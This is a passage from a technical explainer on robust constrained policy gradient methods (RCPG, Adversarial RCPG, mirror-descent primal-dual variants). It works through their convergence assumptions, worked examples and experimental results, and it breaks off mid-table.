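The worst case for reward looks safe, as with the sluggish engine earlier. With a budget of 2.5, the nominal cost of 2.8 would reveal a violation, but the cost of 1.8 under the reward adversary would not. So adding robustness can make the final policy less safe than ordinary constrained training would. In Bossens's later comparison, this version of RCPG scored far below the non-robust one on a navigation task.

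The cost adversary reveals the violation but never stalls the car, so the agent gets no practice at coping with that.

The 2020 derivation contains a partial remedy that the algorithm leaves out. In the equations, the multiplier's gradient still uses the dynamics that are worst for cost, so the update to λ would use the cost of 3.8 whichever dynamics the policy trained on. But the pseudo-code simulates only one trajectory per round and uses that trajectory's cost to update λ.

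### When the worst state changes

The 2021 paper also has an actor-critic version of RCPG, in which a second learned function, the critic, estimates the combined value V − λC of each state. The adversary ranks next states by this estimate, so it attacks the Lagrangian. In contrast, the paper's stated objective has separate worst cases for reward and cost, and the adversary in its main algorithm attacks only one of the two. Bossens later proposed ranking by the combined value as a deliberate correction to RCPG.

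In the example, the combined values are 10 − 5λ for fast, 4 − λ for slow and 0 for stalled. The ranking depends on the price:

| Price λ | Lowest state | Highest state | Expected value | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Stalled | Fast | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 to 2 | Stalled | Slow | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 to 4 | Fast | Slow | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Above 4 | Fast | Stalled | 8.2 | 3.8 |

This adversary behaves like the reward adversary when λ is small and like the cost adversary when λ is large, with an abrupt change in between. As λ passes 2, the worst state switches from stalled to fast, a fifth of the probability moves from the first to the second, and the expected cost rises from 2.6 to 3.6. The combined score V − λC is 0.2 on both sides of the switch, so a plot of the score would not show the jump.

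The multiplier, however, responds to the cost. With a budget of 3, the car's cost is 0.4 under budget just below λ = 2 and 0.6 over just above it, so for a fixed policy λ moves away from 2, as in the hand-solved game. If the policy is also learning, training can cycle instead. Above 2, the agent keeps landing in dense traffic and learns to slow down, which lowers the cost and then λ. Below 2, it keeps stalling and learns to drive faster, which pushes the cost back up.

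The same kind of jump can happen when the multiplier is fixed or absent. With the reward adversary, suppose the true values of slow and stalled are nearly equal. If the estimate for stalled rises from 3.9 to 4.1 while slow stays at 4, the adversary moves a fifth of the probability from stalled to slow. The agent's recent experience and the value estimates that determine the next ranking then come from dynamics that no longer apply.

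Bossens points out that if the critic wrongly rates a state as the worst, the adversary sends extra probability there from every state and action that could lead to it, so the simulator visits that state far too often. He attributes the oscillations in RCPG's training to the abrupt changes this causes. The oscillations did not seem to hurt RCPG's test results in an inventory task. His explanation is that every stock level there can be reached from every other, so oversampling one does less damage.

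### What the convergence theorem assumes

Russel and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that RCPG converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy. The proof treats the policy as updating quickly and the multiplier as updating slowly, and it relies heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that, for every fixed λ, the policy's updates settle at a single policy from any starting point, and that this policy changes smoothly with λ. It also assumes that the multiplier then settles at a single value from any starting point.

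Both assumptions can fail, as the jump between the fast and slow policies at λ = 1.75 and the runaway multiplier showed.

The proof also has a gap. It requires the policy's gradient to change smoothly as the policy changes, and derives this from the smoothness of the policy. But the worst-case dynamics also depend on the policy, and the proof does not account for how they switch abruptly whenever two next states swap places in the ranking.

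The paper justifies moving the multiplier outside the policy search by citing a 2019 strong-duality theorem. That theorem covers only fixed dynamics, and Ganguly, Panaganti and colleagues state in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* that RCMDPs lack strong duality.

### The inventory experiment

The 2020 paper tests RCPG on one problem, inventory management. The state is the stock level, the action is how much to order from a supplier, and customer demand follows a normal distribution. The paper estimates the nominal model from 100 samples of the true transition probabilities for every state and action. The discount factor γ was 0.99.

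Equal sampling gives the L1 set the same radius everywhere, so the experiment doesn't test the case that motivates data-based sets, where the adversary has more freedom in states the data rarely cover. The setting δ = 0.9 is also odd. Russel and colleagues call δ the confidence level, but in their formula a larger δ gives a smaller set. If they entered 0.9 directly, the bound guarantees only a 10% chance that the set contains the true dynamics.

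The paper compares ordinary policy gradient, a robust version without a constraint, and RCPG, which is both robust and constrained. Ordinary policy gradient had a slightly higher expected return than the two robust methods, and RCPG had a higher expected return than the unconstrained robust method. The paper shows these results as return distributions and gives no numerical summary.

The first result is expected, since a robust method gives up some average return to do better in the worst case. The second is strange, because adding a constraint removes options and so can't raise the best achievable return under the same dynamics. The paper doesn't explain this result, but RCPG may have got a higher return because the other method had not finished training, or because of noise.

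The larger problem is that the paper doesn't define the constraint it used in this task, give the budget or report the cost of any policy, so a reader can't tell whether RCPG stayed within budget under any dynamics. The comparison also lacks a method with a constraint but no adversary, which is needed to see what the adversary adds to safety.

### The Lyapunov extension

The 2021 paper extends RCPG with the Lyapunov function, an idea from control theory. This function, W(s), measures how far a system is from a target state. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If W never rises from one step to the next, a system that starts near the target stays near it. For the car, W could be the distance from the centre of the lane.

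The authors use W in two ways. The first is as a constraint, where the cost at each step is the rise in W and the budget is zero. They claim that RCPG then converges to a policy that is stable with probability one. But the constraint applies to the total change in W over a trajectory, while Lyapunov's argument requires that W not rise at any step. Suppose the car starts one metre off centre, swerves to three metres and comes back to one. Without discounting, the total change in W is zero, so the trajectory satisfies the constraint even though W rose during the swerve.

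The other use is reward shaping, adding a bonus to the reward to speed up learning. When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra W(s) − W(s′), so it is rewarded for every move towards the target instead of only at the end. Without discounting, these bonuses add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. If every run ends at the target, every policy receives the same total bonus, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best. The bonuses add up this way on each trajectory separately, so the result holds for any dynamics the adversary picks.

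With discounting, the bonuses no longer cancel. At γ = 0.99 they add up to the starting distance minus 1% of the discounted distance at every later step, so they act as a small penalty for being away from the target. Changing the bonus to W(s) − γW(s′) removes the penalty. The paper's proof sets γ = 1 at the step where discounting would matter.

Shaping can also mislead RCPG's adversary. A state far from the target has more bonus left to collect, so its shaped value is its original value plus W. Suppose the three states in the example are at distances 1, 2 and 12 from the target. Their shaped values are 11, 6 and 12, so the stalled car now ranks highest. An adversary that sorts by shaped value moves probability from stalled to slow, which raises the expected original value from 6.2 to 7. To rank the states correctly, it has to include the bonus paid on arrival, but RCPG's ranking step as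 printed uses only the value of the next state.

The 2021 paper contains no experiments, although it says that experiments on three problem domains validated its algorithms and confirmed that shaping speeds up convergence. The book-chapter version, *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs for Sim2Real Transfer Learning* (Russel, Benosman and colleagues, 2022), drops both claims and lists measuring the speed-up as future work. It also says that choosing a good Lyapunov function is difficult and depends on the system. Some of the missing experiments may be in Russel's doctoral dissertation, *Learning to Act with Robustness* (2021), which covers RCMDPs among other topics and reports results on several problem domains.

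## Adversarial RCPG, a learned adversary that attacks the Lagrangian

Bossens raises three objections to RCPG. The agent maximises a score that combines reward with cost weighted by the Lagrange multiplier, but the adversary attacks only one of the two. The adversary also attacks at full strength from the first episode, when the agent has barely begun to learn and may miss the ordinary situations it most needs to learn from. Finally, the adversary's ranking of next states causes the abrupt switches in the dynamics described earlier.

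He proposes two algorithms in response. RCPG with Robust Lagrangian changes only the target. Adversarial RCPG changes the target and also replaces the sorting with a neural network that learns the attack in small steps.

### Changing only the target

RCPG with Robust Lagrangian keeps the L1 worst-case calculation but ranks next states by V̂ − λĈ. The rest of the training loop is unchanged.

This addresses only the objection about the target. The agent still faces the full worst case from the start, and the ranking can still jump. A change in λ can now also cause a jump, as it does at λ = 2 in the example with the fast, slow and stalled cars.

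### A network in place of the calculation

In Adversarial RCPG, the adversary is itself a policy, π_adv. It takes a state and an action as input and gives a probability for every possible next state. Bossens uses a small network with 100 hidden units, the same size as the agent's. Before training starts, he fits it to the nominal model P̂ over all state-action pairs, so the simulator initially behaves as the data suggest. Each episode then goes as follows:

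1. The agent picks an action and the adversary's network draws the next state, until the episode ends.
2. Working backwards, the algorithm adds up the combined return V − λC that followed each step.
3. The agent makes actions with a high combined return more likely.
4. The multiplier λ moves in proportion to C − d.
5. The adversary makes next states with a high combined return less likely, while a penalty pulls it back towards the nominal model.
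6. A second multiplier adjusts the weight of that penalty.

In the three-state example, the learned adversary moves more gradually than the exact one. The nominal probabilities of fast, slow and stalled are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and at λ = 1 the states' combined values are 5, 3 and 0. The exact adversary changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 immediately. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the network's outputs takes the learned adversary to about 0.47, 0.31 and 0.22. The learned adversary's gradient also changes smoothly as λ passes 2, where the exact adversary shifts a fifth of the probability all at once.

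Given enough steps at a fixed λ, though, the learned adversary would move toward the same worst case and eventually make the same switch. The adversary in the hand-solved game also moved in small steps, and it still diverged along with the multiplier. Gradual changes make the agent's training data more consistent from one episode to the next, but they do not change where the players settle.

### The two gradient theorems

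Bossens derives the two network updates from two theorems. Write V_L for the combined value V − λC from a given state onwards, and Q_L for the same quantity after a given action. The Lagrangian policy gradient theorem is about the agent, whose network has weights θ:

∇_θ V_L(s₀) ∝ E[ Q_L(s, a) · ∇_θ log π(a | s) ]

The left side is the direction of change in θ that raises the combined return from the starting state s₀ fastest. On the right, ∇_θ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s, and Q_L(s, a) weights it by the expected combined return after taking that action. The expectation is over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes under the dynamics P. The proportionality sign omits a constant factor, which the step size absorbs. The budget d does not appear because λd is the same for every policy.

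The proof is short. Reward and cost have the same discount factor, so r − λc can serve as a single reward in an ordinary MDP, and the standard policy gradient theorem applies.

Bossens notes that the theorem holds for any P, including the worst-case dynamics. The argument works when one member of the uncertainty set is clearly the worst, because it stays the worst, or nearly so, after a small change in the policy. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, then allows P to stay fixed when computing the gradient. RCPG's abrupt switches happen where two sets of dynamics tie for worst. The agent's worst-case score has a kink there, and the gradient under either set is correct on only one side of it.

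The Lagrangian adversarial policy gradient theorem is about the adversary, whose network has weights φ:

∇_φ V_L(s₀) = Σ E[ V_L(sₖ₊₁) · ∇_φ log π_adv(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ) ], summed over steps k = 0 to T − 1

T is the length of the episode. At step k the agent is in state sₖ and takes action aₖ, and the adversary draws the next state sₖ₊₁. The logarithm's gradient is the direction that makes this draw more likely, and V_L(sₖ₊₁) is the value the agent can expect from that state on. The adversary updates its parameters in the direction opposite to the sum, so it learns to avoid next states that are good for the agent. The reward and cost of step k do not appear because they depend only on sₖ and aₖ, which the adversary can no longer affect.

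To prove this, Bossens writes V_L at one step as that step's merged reward plus the expected V_L at the next step. Changing φ affects that expectation through both the adversary's current choice and its later choices. The effect of the current choice is one term of the sum. The later effect has the same form one step further on, so repeating the argument until the episode ends gives the remaining terms.

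Bossens and Nitanda point out that this result covers an undiscounted trajectory of T steps, and they prove a discounted version for trajectories that may never end. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, at which an exact gradient would weight a choice made 100 steps into the episode only about 37% as much as the first choice.

Each theorem gives the slope for one player while the others stand still. Neither implies that the players converge when they all move.

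### A second multiplier

Left to itself, π_adv would put all its probability on the worst next state it could find. To keep it close to the data, Bossens gives the adversary a constrained problem of its own:

L_adv = L + λ_adv · Σ over (s, a) of ( ‖π_adv(s, a) − P̂(s, a)‖₁ − α(s, a) )

The adversary minimises L_adv, and the second multiplier, λ_adv, maximises it. This places a limit α on the adversary's distance from the nominal model, and λ_adv sets the penalty for exceeding it. All state-action pairs share a single λ_adv so that the method can scale to large problems.

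Suppose the adversary has reached the limit at some state-action pair and moves a further ε of probability from the best next state to the worst. The agent's score falls by ε times the difference in value between the two states. The L1 distance grows by 2ε, which adds 2ελ_adv to the adversary's penalty. The adversary therefore gains from the move whenever the difference in value exceeds 2λ_adv. In the three-state example at λ = 1, the difference is 5, so the penalty keeps the adversary within the limit only if λ_adv is above 2.5. At λ = 10, the combined values are −40, −6 and 0, so the difference is 40 and λ_adv has to be above 20.

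When the agent exceeds its constraint budget, λ rises and the combined values spread out. A penalty that was large enough to keep the adversary inside the uncertainty set may then be too small until λ_adv also rises. Bossens reports that the learned adversary satisfied the distance limits in practice. RCPG's exact calculation cannot leave the set, and the newer transition update by Bossens and Nitanda also keeps the dynamics inside it by construction.

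### Why the penalty uses random state-action pairs

If the adversary's distance from the nominal model were measured along the simulated trajectory, the adversary could lower the measured distance without reducing its deviation in any state. It controls where the trajectory goes, so it could steer the agent towards states where its deviation is already small. Bossens calls this a "system hack".

Suppose the limit is 0.4 everywhere. On the first step the adversary moves the car onto a bad road, with a deviation of 1.0, and for the next 99 steps it follows the nominal model exactly. The average deviation along the trajectory is 0.01, well under the limit, even though the first transition, which ruined the trip, was far outside the set.

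Bossens therefore draws a fresh random batch of state-action pairs for every gradient of the penalty. The adversary can't influence which pairs are drawn, so it can lower the penalty only by moving closer to the nominal model. The penalty also counts only the excess over α at each pair, so staying well inside the limit at one pair can't make up for exceeding it at another.

The update for λ_adv does use the visited pairs, so the most frequently visited ones have more influence. Bossens sees no risk in this because the measurement changes only the multiplier and never enters the adversary's gradient. The adversary therefore never learns to exploit the measurement, but the multiplier can still move in the wrong direction by accident. On the trip above, the differences between deviation and limit add up to 0.6 − 99 × 0.4 = −39, so λ_adv falls even though the adversary broke the limit.

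### Four moving quantities

Every episode updates the agent's weights, the adversary's weights, λ and λ_adv. The step size is 0.001 for both networks and 0.0001 for both multipliers. In both cases, Bossens picked the smallest value in a small grid of candidates.

He describes the tenfold gap as loosely matching the theory of time-scale separation. The match is loose because that theory usually requires the slow player's step to become vanishingly small relative to the fast player's, whereas here all four steps shrink together and the ratio stays at ten to one. The adversary and the agent also learn at the same speed, so neither has time to finish responding to the other. An entropy bonus with weight 5 gives the agent some of the stabilising curvature described earlier.

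In episode n, the published schedule multiplies the steps by 1/(1 + n/√500), which halves them by about episode 22 and leaves less than 0.5% of their original size at the end of training. Over 5,000 episodes, they add up to about 120 episodes' worth of full-size steps. If the agent exceeded its constraint budget by 1 at every update throughout training, with 100-step episodes, λ would rise by about 1.2 in total.

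The multipliers' starting values therefore matter a great deal. Bossens starts both at 50 in the inventory task, where the agent can respect the constraint early on, and at 1 in the navigation tasks, where it first has to find a route. On the published schedule, unused budget could lower the inventory multiplier by at most about 7. The agent would then always lose at least 42 points for each item over the purchasing limit, compared with a profit margin of 1.50 per item.

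### Three tasks and six methods

In the inventory task, the agent buys items at 2.49, sells them at 3.99 and pays a small storage charge. The constraint cost is the number of items it orders above a purchasing limit, and the budget of 6 allows roughly one excess item every ten steps. The tests cover nine combinations of the mean and spread of customer demand.

The other two tasks are 5-by-5 grids in which the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one quickly without spending too long on costly squares. They differ in several ways:

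| | Safe Navigation 1 | Safe Navigation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Costly squares | 6 at cost 1 | 7 at cost 0.1, 4 at cost 1 |
| Budget d | 3 | 0.4 |
| Longest episode | 200 steps | 100 steps |
| Episodes used to estimate the model | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a move succeeds in the data | 80% | 100% |
| L1 radius α | 0.25 to 0.7 | 0.03 to 0.085 |

In both grids, tests 1A and 2A vary a move's chance of success from 60% to 100%, and the agent stays still when a move fails. Test 1B fixes the chance at 80%, and failures at randomly chosen state-action pairs move the agent to random nearby squares. Test 2B also fixes it at 80%, but failures at some squares push the agent in the most harmful direction.

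Bossens compares Adversarial RCPG with three exact adversaries, which attack the Lagrangian, the reward or the cost, and with two baselines trained on the nominal model. Constrained policy gradient (CPG) has no adversary, and plain policy gradient (PG) has neither an adversary nor a constraint. Bossens trains each method in 20 separate runs of 5,000 episodes, then tests each trained policy 50 times on every test setting.

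In the tests, the agent always takes its most probable action, because Bossens found that this improved performance. The tested policy therefore differs from the one whose cost the multiplier regulated. In the earlier example, a trained car that chose the fast policy 51% of the time would choose it every time in the tests, incurring a cost of 5 against a budget of 3.

These are the penalised returns in the 2023 version of the paper, with a weight of 500 on overshoot:

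| Method | Inventory | Navigation 1A | Navigation 1B | Navigation 2A | Navigation 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial RCPG | −2112.2 ± 1084.6 | **−76.7 ± 20.2** | **−71.9 ± 18.9** | −48.1 ± 9.7 | −1437.2 ± 107.4 |
| Exact, Lagrangian | **31.8 ± 26.3** | −190.5 ± 9.2 | −273.9 ± 81.7 | −316.8 ± 282.0 | −1451.0 ± 221.9 |
| Exact, reward | −3054.4 ± 1282.2 | −4825.8 ± 4537.9 | −4751.3 ± 3965.5 | −275.7 ± 224.0 | −1825.0 ± 391.8 |
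| Exact, cost | −6209.1 ± 1873.0 | −200.0 ± 0.0 | −735.3 ± 312.2 | **−30.6 ± 8.1** | **−1259.3 ± 101.2** |
| CPG | −2631.3 ± 951.0 | −133.6 ± 20.2 | −123.5 ± 18.7 | −259.1 ± 218.3 | −1681.6 ± 421.2 |
| PG | −24937.5 ± 913.1 | −9443.7 ± 6307.1 | −8686.0 ± 5718.3 | −512.4 ± 299.0 | −2395.5 ± 546.5 |

In that version, Bossens says that Adversarial RCPG is always among the top two. In the 2024 revision, its inventory score is −3058.6, which would put it fourth in that column, and Bossens claims only that it has the best overall performance. If the ± figures are standard errors over the 20 runs, the inventory scores of Adversarial RCPG, CPG and the exact reward adversary are too close to rank in either version.

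### Inventory: the exact attack on the Lagrangian wins

The exact Lagrangian adversary has a large lead in inventory. It uses the same algorithm and uncertainty set as the two other exact adversaries, so comparing the three isolates the effect of the target. Attacking the Lagrangian scored 31.8, attacking the reward −3054.4 and attacking the cost −6209.1.

It's surprising that the cost adversary did so badly, because the Lagrangian is mostly cost when the multiplier is above 40. One possible reason is that once the agent stays within its purchasing limit, the estimated costs of all next states are close to zero. The cost adversary then ranks those states mostly by estimation error, while the Lagrangian adversary can still rank them by profit.

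A score of 31.8 is also less impressive than the gap makes it look. The stock starts empty, so an agent that never ordered anything would earn nothing, exceed no limit and score zero. The best method is just over one standard error above zero, and every other method is below zero.

### Navigation 1: the learned attack wins

The exact adversaries fail differently in Safe Navigation 1, where their agents never find a path to the goal. The cost adversary's score of exactly −200, with no spread, is consistent with an agent that loses one point per step, stays within budget and wanders for the full 200 steps. Bossens suggests that these agents learn to avoid the grey squares without getting closer to the goal. Adversarial RCPG starts from the nominal model, so the agent has time to learn a few workable routes before the dynamics become harder.

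CPG's second place supports this. CPG, which trained with no adversary, did better than all three agents that faced the exact worst case, including on tests with altered dynamics. With α up to 0.7, the exact adversary can redirect up to 35% of the probability after a move, starting in the first episode.

The learned adversary leads CPG by only about two standard errors on both tests. If a successful trip takes about 15 steps, the means and error bars are consistent with about two thirds of the runs with the learned adversary finding the goal, compared with about a third of the CPG runs. The very low scores of the exact reward adversary may be due to one or two runs, since a single disastrous run in 20 produces an error bar almost as large as the mean.

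### Navigation 2: the attack on cost wins

In Safe Navigation 2, the cost adversary comes first on both tests and Adversarial RCPG second. Bossens argues that avoiding the costly squares is much harder here than finding the goal, so an adversary that concentrates on cost gives the agent more useful practice. The lead is small, less than 1.5 standard errors on each test. The exact Lagrangian adversary's much lower score on test 2A could again come from one bad run.

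The policy that placed first on test 2B was still unsafe. Bossens scores the tests without discounting and scales the budget up to match, from 0.4 to about 0.63. If the agent loses one point per step, its reward return is at least −100, so a penalised return of −1259 implies an average overshoot of at least 2.3, which puts the average total at more than four times the budget.

In Safe Navigation 2, the uncertainty set excludes all the test dynamics except the one setting in 2A where every move succeeds. The data for this task come from a grid where every move succeeds, and with α at most 0.085 the set allows failure rates up to roughly 4%. The other tests have failure rates of 10% to 40%, so they evaluate each policy on dynamics that no adversary was allowed to show it. In Safe Navigation 1, by contrast, changing the success rate by ten percentage points moves the dynamics by an L1 distance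 of 0.2, which is within the allowed radius everywhere.

### Oscillating and smooth training

In Bossens's training curves for inventory and Safe Navigation 1, the reward and overshoot of agents trained against the exact adversaries oscillate widely from episode to episode, which he attributes to those abrupt switches. The curves for Adversarial RCPG in Safe Navigation 1 are much smoother, which he reasons is because it starts from the nominal model and changes gradually.

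In Safe Navigation 2, all the RCPG variants train about equally smoothly. Bossens attributes this to the narrower uncertainty set, which leaves less room for jumps, and to the shorter episodes, which reduce the difference between the worst case and the average case.

The curves don't predict the test results. The exact Lagrangian adversary oscillated in both inventory and Safe Navigation 1, but it had the best test results in inventory, while its agent in Safe Navigation 1 never learned to reach the goal. According to Bossens, oversampling one stock level does little harm, whereas the agent in the grid has to learn a whole sequence of moves.

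Each curve also shows performance under that method's own simulated dynamics, so part of the difference comes from the simulator and not the agent. An adversary that stayed close to the nominal model would produce smooth curves whether or not training against it made the agent more robust. Because the step sizes shrink this fast, how far the learned adversary moved matters as much as how smoothly it moved.

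### Target, gradual learning and the size of the set

Adversarial RCPG changes several things at once, and comparing the six methods cannot fully separate their effects. It has the same target as the exact Lagrangian adversary, so the target cannot explain the difference in their results. But the learned adversary changes gradually, uses sampled returns instead of a critic's estimates, and has a penalty instead of a hard limit. It may also have been a weaker opponent. Any of these could explain why its agents found the goal in Safe Navigation 1.

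Bossens also did not train a learned adversary on reward alone or cost alone. The results with exact adversaries show that the target matters when the attack is immediate, but the best target was the Lagrangian in inventory and cost in Safe Navigation 2. Whether a gradual attack on cost would have beaten both winners in the grids is an open question. An exact adversary whose radius grew from zero during training would also be a useful test, because it would be gradual without being learned.

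The two grids differ in the size of the uncertainty set but also in other ways, including layout, budget and episode length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the set's size. Training all six methods on Safe Navigation 1 with a model estimated from 10,000 episodes would narrow the set without changing the task. If the exact adversaries then trained smoothly and reached the goal, their earlier trouble was probably due to the width of the set, and a learned adversary would matter mainly when data are scarce.

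## Mirror descent with nested loops and what its guarantee covers

In Adversarial RCPG, the agent and the adversary learn at the same speed, and only a penalty keeps the adversary near the uncertainty set. Bossens and Nitanda keep the Lagrangian as the adversary's target, but in each round their agent takes several steps, the adversary takes several steps without leaving the set, and the multiplier takes one. They call the theoretical algorithm Robust Sample-based PMD-PD, after policy mirror descent-primal dual, a method by Liu and colleagues for CMDPs with fixed dynamics. The version for neural networks is called MDPO-Robust-Lagrangian.

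### Mirror descent on probabilities

An ordinary gradient step maximizes the improvement in score predicted by the current slope, minus a penalty on the squared distance moved. Squared distance suits a car's speed but suits probabilities less well. Raising an action's probability from 50% to 51% covers the same distance as raising it from 1% to 2%, although the second change doubles how often the agent takes the action. A large enough step can also push a probability below zero.

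Mirror descent swaps the squared distance for a measure that fits the quantity. For a policy, the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over actions of π(a) · log(π(a)/π_old(a)). The small problem then has an exact solution:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(η · Q_L(s, a))

Q_L is the combined value of an action, as before. Suppose two actions start at 50% each and have combined values of 2 and 1. With η = 1, one step makes the better action e times as likely as the other, so their probabilities become 73% and 27%. A second step makes them 88% and 12%, and no action's probability ever reaches zero.

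The algorithm also penalises KL distance from the policy that the agent held at the start of the round. This penalty provides curvature, as does the entropy bonus that Lu, Ding and their co-authors use. The penalty fades as the policy settles, so it does not shift the solution. The entropy bonus shifts it slightly, because it never stops favouring random behaviour.

The pull is very strong in the theory. Its weight is

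α = 2γ² m η_λ / (1 − γ)³

where m is the number of constraints and η_λ is the multiplier's step size, which the theorem sets to 1. With one constraint and γ = 0.99, α is about two million. Given the paper's bounds on the score, the ratio between two actions' probabilities can then change by only about 1% per round while the multiplier is near zero.

### One round of training

Training starts from a uniformly random policy and the nominal model. The multiplier starts at max(0, η_λ(d − C)), so unused budget makes it positive. A round has three stages:

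1. With the dynamics and the multiplier fixed, the agent estimates Q_L for every state and action from simulated trajectories and takes a mirror step. It repeats this several times.
2. With the new policy and the multiplier fixed, the adversary estimates the value of every possible next state and takes several mirror steps towards dynamics that lower the agent's score.
3. The algorithm simulates the new policy under the new dynamics, measures C and updates the multiplier once.

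The estimates in the first two stages require a simulator that can start from any state and action, which a physical car cannot do.

### The adversary's loop

The second stage is transition mirror ascent, a method that Wang and colleagues developed for robust MDPs without constraints. ("Ascent" refers to the cost convention, in which the adversary maximises.) For each state-action pair, the adversary picks the next-state distribution p in the uncertainty set that minimises

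η_p · Σ p(s′) G(s, a, s′) + α_p · distance(p, p_old)

G(s, a, s′) is the agent's combined value if action a in state s leads to s′, including the reward and cost of that transition. The search covers only members of the set, so the adversary needs no second multiplier to keep it inside the set.

The earlier three-state example at λ = 1 shows how this method differs from both versions of RCPG. With KL as the distance and a step size of 0.1, the first update changes the probabilities of fast, slow and stalled from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.42, 0.31 and 0.28, and the second gives 0.34, 0.30 and 0.36. A third unconstrained update would exceed the L1 limit of 0.4, so it stops at the set's boundary. The adversary gets close to the exact worst case within one round, while the agent's policy changes only between rounds.

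Bossens and Nitanda prove that this loop finds the worst dynamics even when sampling makes its value estimates slightly wrong. If every estimate of G is within e of the truth and the steps grow on a suitable schedule, then after t steps the adversary's shortfall is at most

(1 − 1/M)ᵗ · 3F/(1 − γ) + 4M·e/(1 − γ)

F bounds the combined reward at one step. M is the largest ratio, over all policies and dynamics, between how often a run visits a state and how likely it is to start there. M is finite only if a run can start in any state. On a 25-square grid with uniform starts, M is at most 25. With M = 25, the first term halves every 17 steps, but the second is 10,000 times the estimation error when γ = 0.99.

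This loop can't get stuck at a poor stationary point because, as Grand-Clément explains, finding the worst dynamics for a fixed policy over a rectangular uncertainty set is an ordinary MDP. The guarantee holds for one fixed policy and multiplier, and doesn't cover later changes to either.

The paper extends the loop to sets that are not rectangular, such as one that applies the same brake wear at every speed. The adversary searches using the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the real one. This raises the number of samples needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε³ to 1/ε⁵. It also leaves an error that depends on how far the set is from rectangular, and more training does not remove it.

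### The augmented multiplier

The agent doesn't train on λ directly. It uses an augmented multiplier, which adds the latest violation a second time:

λ̃ = λ + η_λ(C − d)

After each round, λ itself moves to

max( λ + η_λ(C − d), −η_λ(C − d) )

When the budget has slack, the second entry keeps λ at or above η_λ(d − C), so the augmented multiplier cannot fall below zero and needs no separate clipping step. According to Bossens and Nitanda, this gives a smoother Lagrangian than clipping and improves the convergence results.

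λ̃ is algebraically related to two remedies from the hand-solved games. λ accumulates past violations and the extra term responds to the present one, so λ̃ works like a controller with integral and proportional terms. While the maximum is inactive, λ̃ changes from one round to the next by η_λ times the difference between twice the current violation and the previous one, which is an optimistic step.

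In the pace game, with the agent moving before the multiplier and both step sizes at 0.1, the ordinary multiplier makes the two players circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. The augmented multiplier moves them toward it, and in the long run the squared distance shrinks by about 1% per round, or by 4% if worn brakes double the cost. The augmented multiplier can still change abruptly. For example, if a policy has 0.5 of unused budget with λ̃ = 0, and the next policy exceeds the budget by 0.1, then with a step size of 1 a clipped multiplier rises from 0 to 0.1 and the augmented one to 0.7.

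### Which rates survive in the published version

An August 2025 version of the paper claims three convergence rates. With exact gradients, the error falls in proportion to 1/T when the mirror step uses squared distance, and exponentially in T when the objective includes entropy regularisation. With sampled estimates, the error falls roughly as T^(−1/3), where T is the number of samples, so halving it takes about eight times as many samples.

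The two exact rates are for the "robust Lagrangian" and probably assume a fixed multiplier λ. Fixing λ reduces the problem to an ordinary robust MDP with no constraint. The August version makes this reduction explicitly at each round, and it lists the same two rates for RMCPMD, the unconstrained method from which the adversary's loop is taken. A fast rate at a fixed λ would mean that the agent quickly learns the best response to that λ, but the value of λ could still be wrong.

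In the later version, the exact-gradient analysis covers only the adversary's loop, with the policy and the multiplier held fixed. Bossens and Nitanda claim only the sampled rate in the abstract they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

That rate comes from the nesting. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε rounds with about 1/ε² samples each, or 1/ε³ samples in total, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and costs, a convex rectangular uncertainty set, a starting distribution that covers every state, and an upper limit B, known or unknown, on the multiplier. It also assumes that a single policy stays under budget by some margin under every dynamics in the set. The August version required only a safe policy for each dynamics separately, which is the weaker condition described earlier.

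### How the proof handles value and cost

Let πₖ and Pₖ be the policy and dynamics in round k, and π* the optimal robust policy. The theorem bounds two averages over the K rounds:

- the average of V(π*, Pₖ) − V(πₖ, Pₖ) is at most of order ε
- the average of C(πₖ, Pₖ) − d is at most of order ε

The value bound uses the mirror step. Under Pₖ, each new policy scores nearly as well as π* on the current Lagrangian, apart from a term that measures how much closer to π* the policy has moved. These terms mostly cancel when summed over rounds, but not completely, because the dynamics change between rounds. The proof bounds the remainder using properties of the uncertainty set.

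The cost bound follows from the multiplier update, which raises λ by at least η_λ(C − d) each time. The violations therefore sum to at most the total rise in λ divided by η_λ. If λ stays bounded, the average violation shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

Neither argument needs strong duality for the robust problem. Bossens and Nitanda say this may be hard to guarantee even with their stronger feasibility condition, and they compare the run directly with π*. They still use duality for each fixed member of the set, where it is a standard property of CMDPs, to help keep the multiplier bounded.

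Both results are averages over training, and they measure cost only under the dynamics the adversary chose. The paper uses a third result for the other dynamics in the set.

### The robust Lagrangian and its cap

The third result concerns a policy's score after both opponents have done their worst:

Φ(π) = min over P in 𝒫, min over 0 ≤ λ ≤ B of V(π, P) − λ(C(π, P) − d)

The paper presents this as a related alternative to separate worst cases, one that needs only a single simulator. Without the cap B the two formulations define the same strict problem, as shown earlier. With the cap, the inner minimum over λ is always at 0 or B, and the score becomes

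Φ(π) = min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P) − B · max(0, C(π, P) − d)

This is the worst-case penalised return with weight B. A policy can increase this return by exceeding the budget slightly if doing so adds more than B in reward per unit of excess. A higher cap discourages this, but the constants in the theorem grow with the multiplier.

According to the theorem, Φ(πₖ) is within order ε of Φ(π*) on average. To prove it, Bossens and Nitanda add an error term to each round for the gap between the current multiplier and the one that would lower the policy's score most. The derivation multiplies that gap by the constraint violation under the joint worst case, the P and λ that together minimise the score. The lemma as printed appears to use the violation under the adversary's current dynamics instead, which can have the opposite sign.

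To illustrate the difference, suppose the agent drives fast or slow at the start of a trip, and the budget is 2.5. If it drives fast, the adversary chooses the sluggish engine, the worn brakes, or any mixture of the two.

| Choice | Sluggish engine | Worn brakes |
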